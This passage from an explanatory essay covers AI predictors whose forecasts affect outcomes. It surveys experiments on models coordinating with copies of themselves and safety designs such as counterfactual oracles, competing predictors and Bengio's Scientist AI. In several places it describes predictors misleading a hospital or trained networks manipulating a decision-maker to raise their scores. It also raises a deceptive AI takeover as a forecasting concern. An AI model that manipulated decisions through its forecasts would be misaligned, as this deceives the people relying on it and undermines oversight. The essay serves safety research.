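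The prompts told each model that it was playing either "another AI agent" or a model with its own name. The claim that the opponent had the same name was false in the first two studies, because GPT-4o always played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 always played Qwen3. The prompts also told the models to favor the common good, told them to favor themselves, or gave neither instruction. Long and Teplica ran 100 games for each combination.

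In the first study, telling models that they were playing themselves generally made them contribute more when instructed to be selfish and less when instructed to favor the common good, though Llama 4 was an exception. The largest differences were about 4 points out of 10.

The effect depended heavily on the setup. When a selfish Sonnet 4 played a GPT-4o that favored the common good, it contributed 3.9 points more per round on average if the prompt said it was playing against itself. In the second study, Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the opponent's name each round and no longer asked for reasoning. In the same comparison, Sonnet 4 then contributed 0.3 points less.

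In a third study, four real copies of each model played together. Copies of Sonnet 4 that favored the common good contributed up to almost 2.5 points more when they knew they were playing copies. So information about identity can change a model's behavior, but not in a consistent direction. The name may also have affected behavior by indicating how capable the opponent was. None of these games tests a free prediction, because the models' choices earned them different numbers of points.

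### Copies that have to match or differ

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest existing test of a free choice. People and 16 language models answered open questions, such as to name a letter of the alphabet or a city. In one version, any valid answer earned the reward. In another, participants had to give the same answer as a partner they couldn't contact, and in a third, they had to give a different answer from their partner's. People had human partners, and in the main comparison each model's partner was another copy of itself.

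When any valid answer would do, every model agreed with its copy much more often than people agreed with each other. When matching was rewarded, copies agreed 72% of the time, compared with 31% for people. When differing was rewarded, copies still agreed 27% of the time, while people agreed 3.5% of the time.

The matching game is like a two-speaker version of the truth-teller, since any letter is a correct answer if the copy also gives it. Two copies can succeed by sharing a default, without either reasoning about the other. If a model picks one letter with probability 0.85 and spreads the rest thinly over the others, two independent copies match about 0.85² ≈ 72% of the time.

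The same default makes it harder for copies to differ when they have to. Independent copies do best by choosing evenly among all the options, which for 26 letters would make them match only 3.8% of the time. Ballestero and colleagues found that making outputs more random helped copies differ but made matching harder. Telling a model to list many answers and then pick one at random also helped copies differ.

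The models didn't rely only on default answers, since copies agreed more when matching was rewarded than when any valid answer would do. In their written reasoning, they also discussed which answers would stand out to a partner. But telling them that their partner was an identical copy made little difference to their success on average, though it changed what they wrote about the partner. Recognizing a copy of oneself therefore seems to contribute much less to matching than having the same habits.

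In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that the other player was running the same model, then had them play one-shot games without communicating. A pair scored 0 if it did as well as a standard game-theoretic equilibrium, 1 for the best joint result and −1 for the worst. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best result in five of seven kinds of two-player game. Several smaller open models did well when the copies had to make the same choice but scored below −0.5 when they had to choose differently.

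Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the successes partly to the models' knowledge that they were playing copies. But every model received that information, so the experiment can't show how they would have played without it. Ballestero and colleagues found that such information changed little, which is a reason to be cautious about this explanation. Self-prediction training also helped little, as Binder and colleagues' trained version of GPT-4o scored 0 on a test of coordination among copies, up from −0.05 for the untrained version.

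The models can choose any letter in these games, but the games don't test for a hidden preference among letters. Two copies that both answer "K" get the same reward as two that both answer "Q", so a model that cared about the consequences of its answers would have no reason to prefer either letter.

### The missing experiment

The claim that hidden preferences decide a free choice remains untested. Qwen's "apple" and the copies' shared answers show that defaults can settle free choices, but none of these experiments gave equally accurate answers different consequences and then swapped the consequences. The claim that a predictor becomes a decision-maker when it recognizes itself is also untested. Long and Teplica changed what models were told about their opponent's identity, and Ballestero and colleagues changed the information models had about their partner, but neither experiment required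 a model to predict a word it was about to print.

The swap test could address both claims if half the sessions revealed that the model itself was printing the word and half mentioned only "a machine".

The invented figures below show the probability of "red" when it helps flood relief, followed by the probability when it helps a chess club.

| What settles the answer | Prompt mentions "a machine" | Prompt reveals that the machine is the model |
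|---|---|---|
| A default | 60%, 60% | 60%, 60% |
| A preference that doesn't need self-recognition | 75%, 45% | 75%, 45% |
| A preference that self-recognition triggers | 60%, 60% | 75%, 45% |

The tester should avoid pairs of words where the model already strongly favors one. An influence that doubles the odds of a word raises its probability from 50% to 67%, but if the word starts at 97%, it rises only to 98.5%. With an open model, the tester could read the probabilities directly instead of estimating them from thousands of sampled words.

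Some sessions should ask for a forecast that can be wrong, such as how often the model prints "red" in other sessions that never see the forecast. The forecast would decide where the money went. If swapping the charities changed these forecasts too, the model would be giving up accuracy to favor a charity, not just breaking a tie. The tester should also check, in separate copies of each session, whether the model understood that either word would be correct and whether it knew that the word was its own. If the model recognized itself without the hint, comparing sessions with and without the hint would be less informative.

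Running the experiment on one model at each stage of training could show where any preference came from. If the model already followed the charities after pretraining, it probably learned to do so from text about people making choices. If it started only after preference training, the preference more likely came from the human judgments used in that training.

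## Designs that tie the answer to something outside the predictor

A predictor's preferences wouldn't matter if every question had one correct answer that didn't depend on the reply. Several designs are meant to achieve this for forecasts that people read and act on. They help less with a machine that names the word it is printing, because its reply comes true even if nobody reads it.

### Scoring only the hidden answers

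*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a "counterfactual oracle", where an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. After the oracle answers, a random draw determines whether anyone will read the answer. Usually the operators switch the oracle off without any reward and then read the answer. Occasionally, say once in 100 questions, there is an "erasure", in which nobody ever reads the answer. Instead, an automatic checker waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.

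If F is the quantity to forecast and o is the answer, the reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where S is the scoring rule, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle earns nothing when people read its answer, so its best answer is the expected value of F given an erasure. Nobody can react to an erased answer, so the oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody saw its forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When a forecast was public, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would otherwise have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the network publicly forecast 6. Only a public forecast of 10.5 would have come true for that company. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones. The design gives each question a single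 answer, but that answer may be wrong if people read it.

Erasure doesn't tie the answer to anything outside the predictor when the question is "Which word are you printing?" The machine still prints a word during an erasure, and the checker compares that word with itself, so "red" and "blue" would both get full marks. If the machine gives a probability and a program draws the word from it, certainty about either word still has the best expected score. Hiding the answer stops it from affecting the target through readers, but here the answer is the target. The design would work for "Which word will the public screen show?" if an operator displayed a default word during erasures, because the oracle would then forecast the operator's word.

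Other oracles can also restore the influence that hiding removes. Suppose two companies run the same program on the same question, and each hides 1% of its answers at random. When the first company hides an answer, the second publishes an identical one 99% of the time, and readers react to that. For this reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer is erased. The companies could use a shared random number to hide their answers at the same time. That wouldn't stop an oracle from treating its own answer as evidence of what similar oracles had already answered, a possibility raised in a comment on the forum post *Oracle paper*.

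Armstrong (2019) explains in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that training a predictor only on hidden answers doesn't require a reward, because an ordinary sequence predictor can learn from just the cases where its answer was hidden. But *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that the resulting model is safer only if it learns to ignore its own influence, which depends on how it represents the case in which nobody reads its answer.

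Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design limits the oracle to a short list of answers, so that it can't write a long, manipulative message. A list of "red" and "blue" would be short enough, but they say the worst questions for this design are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely, which is what happens when a machine names the word it is printing.

### An oracle with no model of itself

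A predictor can't plan to use its influence if it doesn't represent that it has any. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), Steven Byrnes proposed a system that learns from data, such as everything on the internet, to build a probabilistic model of the world that contains no concept of "me". The system could represent that a certain computer answers questions without recognizing itself as that computer.

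A commenter on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* agreed that such a system would probably be safe but objected that nobody knew how to build one. Byrnes replaced the proposal with another, *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, and later said he was no longer excited about that direction either. Lacking a self-model might not be enough to prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, since Maxwell had shown that a machine could make them just by modeling another forecaster that was always right.

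Suppose Byrnes's oracle is the machine in room 12, and someone asks it how likely that machine is to print "red" next. It would treat this as an ordinary question and look up what the machine had printed before. One standard rule for making the forecast adds one to the number of times "red" has appeared and divides by the total number of words printed plus two. The first forecast is 1/2. If a program draws the word from that forecast and gets "red", the next forecast is 2/3, and after another "red" it is 3/4.

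Every forecast is exactly right, and the forecasts eventually settle near a value that depends on luck in the early draws. Before the first draw, the long-run share of "red" is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, as in the classic urn problem where each draw adds a ball of the drawn color. The machine generated the entire record, even though it looks like outside evidence.

### Forecasting a world without predictors

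Hubinger and colleagues consider changing the situation that a model forecasts. For example, a user can write a prompt that describes a world in which nobody reads the model's forecasts. But people seldom ignore a powerful predictor, so the model might forecast as if something strange had happened in that world, such as a takeover by a deceptive AI.

Their improved version uses a random draw, as the counterfactual oracle does. People commit to ignoring the forecast if a random number generator produces a certain number, and the user asks the model what happens in that case. The model then has less reason to suspect anything strange, unless it thinks someone tampered with the generator. Other predictors remain a problem, because if another AI forecasts what this model would have said and people read that forecast, the model's answer still affects them. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that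 the imagined world should contain no powerful AI systems.

Another possible design is to ask only about times before the predictor existed. A forecast can't cause anything in the past, but the predictor might treat its own later creation as a fixed fact and describe only pasts that lead to it.

Hubinger and colleagues prefer to use a predictor to forecast what people would write. Developers could label every training document with its web address and date, so that a user could ask for the text of a page by a particular human author. This becomes risky when the user asks for better work than people are likely to produce. They point out that a superb chess game from 1990 was probably played by people, while one from 2022 was almost certainly played by a computer.

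Bayes's rule shows how quickly this problem can grow. Suppose a model gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hidden AI already exists and could produce any document. If people alone had a 1 in 100 chance of producing the requested document, the model should give a 9% chance that the AI wrote it. If people had only a 1 in 10,000 chance, the model should give a 91% chance that the AI wrote it.

These methods replace the question when applied to the machine that names its own word. A world without predictors contains no such machine. If the author is a named chemist, the model must instead predict which word she would write. She could also be right with either word, but she has habits that the model can estimate from her other writing. That estimate could be wrong, although nobody could check it if she was never asked the question.

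### Setting predictors against each other

Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. One kind of patient has a 90% risk with ordinary care and a 20% risk with extra care. If the hospital asks for a single forecast, the best-scoring answer is exactly 70%. That is the highest forecast that doesn't trigger extra care, so the patient's true risk stays at 90%.

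The hospital could ask for the risk under each kind of care, but a lone predictor could still improve its score by misleading the hospital, like the forecaster who diverted drivers to Route B. If the predictor honestly reports 90% with ordinary care and 20% with extra care, the patient gets extra care and the expected logarithmic score is −0.50. If it falsely reports 95% with extra care instead, the patient gets ordinary care and the expected score rises to −0.33.

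Hudson's solution is to use two or more predictors. With two, each one's reward is its own score minus the other's. For each kind of care, the hospital uses whichever forecast is more favorable. Suppose one predictor reports 90% without extra care and 95% with it, while the other is honest. The hospital uses the honest predictor's 20% forecast for extra care and gives that care. The honest predictor scores −0.50 and the other scores −2.41, so their rewards are 1.91 and −1.91. When both forecasts are accurate, steering the hospital towards a more predictable outcome raises both scores equally, so neither predictor's reward increases.

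Hudson proves that if all the predictors know the true probabilities, the decision-maker takes its preferred action in every equilibrium. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only rules of this zero-sum kind can achieve this.

Hudson also tested the method on neural networks in an invented world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately let the networks gain by influencing which action the decision-maker took. Without competition, they became very accurate about the chosen action, but their accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competition, accuracy rose on both measures and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

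A second experiment started with networks that had already learned to manipulate the decision-maker. Hudson had two slightly different forecasts from the same network compete with each other. This reduced the manipulation faster and further than just removing the reward for influence.

The method assumes that once the decision-maker has chosen an action, the forecasts no longer affect the outcome. In Hudson's example, a diner compares restaurants but not dishes. A forecast of a disappointing meal might lead the diner to order something cheap, so the forecast still affects the meal. A machine that names its own word also breaks this assumption, unless printing "red" and printing "blue" are themselves the actions. If they are, the forecasts are trivial, the predictors tie, and the decision-maker picks the word it prefers.

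Competition could still help in a game that Hudson's theorems don't cover. Suppose a machine prints one of two words and a rival forecasts the word without seeing it. The machine is always right about its own word, so it scores 0, and its reward is 0 minus the rival's score. If it always prints "red", the rival learns to predict this and also scores 0, so the machine gains nothing. If it prints "red" 80% of the time, it gains 0.50 on average. It gains the most, 0.69, by printing each word half the time. A preference for "red" would therefore lower the machine's reward, as long as the rival could learn of it.

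### Separating facts from what people said

Bengio and colleagues' disinterested predictor is part of a larger design called Scientist AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) compares it to a scientist who tries to explain the world, in contrast to an agent that tries to change it. (LawZero is a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio co-leads.)

An ordinary language model learns to write what people write, including their mistakes and expressions of their goals. Bengio and colleagues would first rewrite the training text as statements that are definitely true or false. A measurement, a program's output or a proved theorem becomes a factual statement. Nearly everything else becomes a record that someone said it, with the source and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward becomes the statement that its FAQ contained this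 claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. A greeting such as "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but it is true that a certain person said it.

The predictor then has to explain these records. If someone claimed that a drug works, the possible explanations must include "The drug works." A component called the Explainer proposes explanations, and the predictor gives each a probability. A single fact about the drug can explain reports by many people in different places, so Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to rely heavily on facts. A user could then ask for the probability that the drug works and get a different number from the probability that a doctor would say it works. Bengio (2025) argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that such a system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie.

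One objection is that confirmed facts are rare outside mathematics and science, so the predictor might not learn what a factual statement means in other subjects. Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor gets practice whenever it has to estimate whether someone's claim is true. They treat its success in learning this as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether its answers agree across paraphrases and translations.

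Separating factual statements from records of what people said doesn't determine which word a self-predicting machine prints. "The machine in room 12 will print 'red' at noon" is a factual statement, but if that machine is the one making the prediction, it can make the statement true or false by what it prints.

### Keeping a forecast's effects out of training

Developers train the predictor toward one target, the probabilities that follow from its starting beliefs (the prior) and a fixed collection of records. The target is fixed before anyone uses the predictor, so releasing a forecast can't change it. Because developers must not reward a predictor for its forecasts' effects, they also can't choose among versions by how well their published forecasts came true. They can use later events only as data for training a new predictor. The new predictor would learn from events that the old one's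 forecasts had influenced, but nobody would have rewarded the old one for that influence.

The predictor must still be able to forecast the effects of forecasts, so Bengio and colleagues distinguish its internal estimate from the forecast that the system releases. They write do(release q) for releasing the forecast q, the same notation used for a model's own choice between the prize and the frog. With this notation, the release changes what the predictor expects to happen next but not its beliefs about the past. Otherwise, the predictor might reason that the system would release a 90% forecast of a bank run only if the bank was already in trouble.

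Developers could teach this by creating toy situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. They must prevent any training signal from passing back through the released forecast, which they could do with a stop-gradient.

A released forecast q is consistent if

q = Q(run | do(release q)),

where Q is the predictor's probability. In the bank example, the predictor would find that 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are consistent. The choice among them falls to the separate, auditable program, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold. If no forecast is consistent, the scaffold can release the one with the smallest error. For the device that printed "blue" when the forecast for "red" was above 0.5 and "red" otherwise, that forecast is 0.5, which is still wrong by 0.5.

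The scaffold can also release no forecast. A guardrail blocks any forecast that would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by too much compared with releasing none. Suppose the chance of a run is 5% if no forecast is released. Releasing 0.1 would make it 10% and raise the log-odds by 0.75, while releasing 0.9 would make it 90% and raise the log-odds by 5.14. With a limit of 1, the guardrail would allow the first forecast and block the second.

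### Whether this settles a self-forecast

Bengio and colleagues' formal language prevents a question from referring directly to its own answer. Its bottom level contains ordinary statements about the world, and each higher level adds statements about the forecasts that the system releases for questions from lower levels. This resembles the stack of languages that grew out of Tarski's work and has the same limitation. A question about the machine in room 12 belongs to the bottom level, but its answer may still depend on the forecast.

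For that machine, the predictor can correctly work out that releasing 0.2 would give "red" a 20% chance and releasing 0.9 would give it a 90% chance. Any forecast would be accurate once released, so the scaffold has to choose one. If neither word could cause harm, its safety criterion doesn't help it choose, so a programmer has to supply a default.

The predictor can also give a probability for "red" without knowing which forecast the system will release, by averaging over the possible forecasts, weighted by its prior. If the prior treats every forecast from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the average is 0.5. This answer is unique, but the prior determines it.

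Consequence invariance, Bengio and colleagues' condition for detecting a predictor that favors some outcomes, also can't detect a preference that is already in the prior. They note that if the prior had been certain of one consistent forecast, that forecast would have been the honest answer and would have satisfied the condition. They assume a neutral prior, which is reasonable for a proof, but developers still have to find one.

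Bengio and colleagues' argument that dangerous predictors are rare is also less useful here, because it concerns harms that require many coordinated errors. In one illustration, a chatbot seriously harms 100 users only if the predictor wrongly approves 100 critical replies to each. If each error independently had a 1% chance of occurring, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). Bengio and colleagues don't assume independence, but the calculation illustrates why they expect such patterns of error to be rare. A harm that required only the word "red" would need no coordination. A predictor that picked its word by a coin toss would cause it half the time.

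Another objection is that a model might use knowledge it doesn't report. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer has to put its reasoning into statements people can inspect, and that the predictor evaluates each one. They concede that some of the model's knowledge might never appear in words. They also say that finding many dangerous predictors would refute their claim that such predictors are rare, but that finding none wouldn't prove it.

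The paper sets requirements for rewriting the training text but doesn't give a finished method. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that honesty requires changing only the training objective and how developers process the data. Critics argue that other AI systems are advancing so quickly that Scientist AI might arrive too late to matter.

### Refusing, reporting or asking about another run

Simpler remedies don't need a new training method. A system could refuse to forecast its own output, but it can't always recognize such questions from their wording. A better test is to ask a reliable model of the system what the chance of "red" would be after a forecast of 0 and after a forecast of 1. If the answers are close to 0 and 1, the forecast strongly affects the outcome, and the system should refuse. When 99% of runs complied and the rest ignored the forecast, the answers would have been 0.003 and 0.993.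 The system would refuse even though 0.3 was correct, but little would be lost because an observer could hardly tell that 0.3 was more accurate than other forecasts.

Refusing to answer can also have consequences. If a bank's software rejects a loan whenever it gets no answer, each refusal by the predictor causes a rejection. Bengio and colleagues assume that refusing is the safer option and say that other cases need separate analysis. A fixed rule should also determine when the predictor refuses, because a predictor that could decide for itself might use refusals to steer events.

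The system could instead report that several answers are consistent. This is honest and leaves the choice to the reader, but the report can also affect the outcome. If a newspaper prints "10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate," depositors may react differently than they would to any one of those figures. The newspaper would do better to print "If we published only 10%, it would be accurate." That statement stays true however depositors react to it, but it doesn't tell them how likely a run is now.

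The machine that names its word has a similar problem. If someone asks which word it will print next and it replies, "Either word would be correct," the next word is "Either", not "red" or "blue". It could accurately reply that "red" or "blue" would have been correct as a one-word reply.

Asking a model about a separate run gives a single answer that can be wrong, as with the model that printed "red" in 80% of fresh sessions. A user could check that answer to within about 2.5 percentage points by opening 1,000 sessions. This is the best of the three remedies for anyone who wants to know how the model usually behaves.

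This design works only if the other sessions get a different question and never receive the forecast. If a deterministic machine were asked in every session what it answers in the others, either word would be correct, as it was for the two computers that ran the same program.
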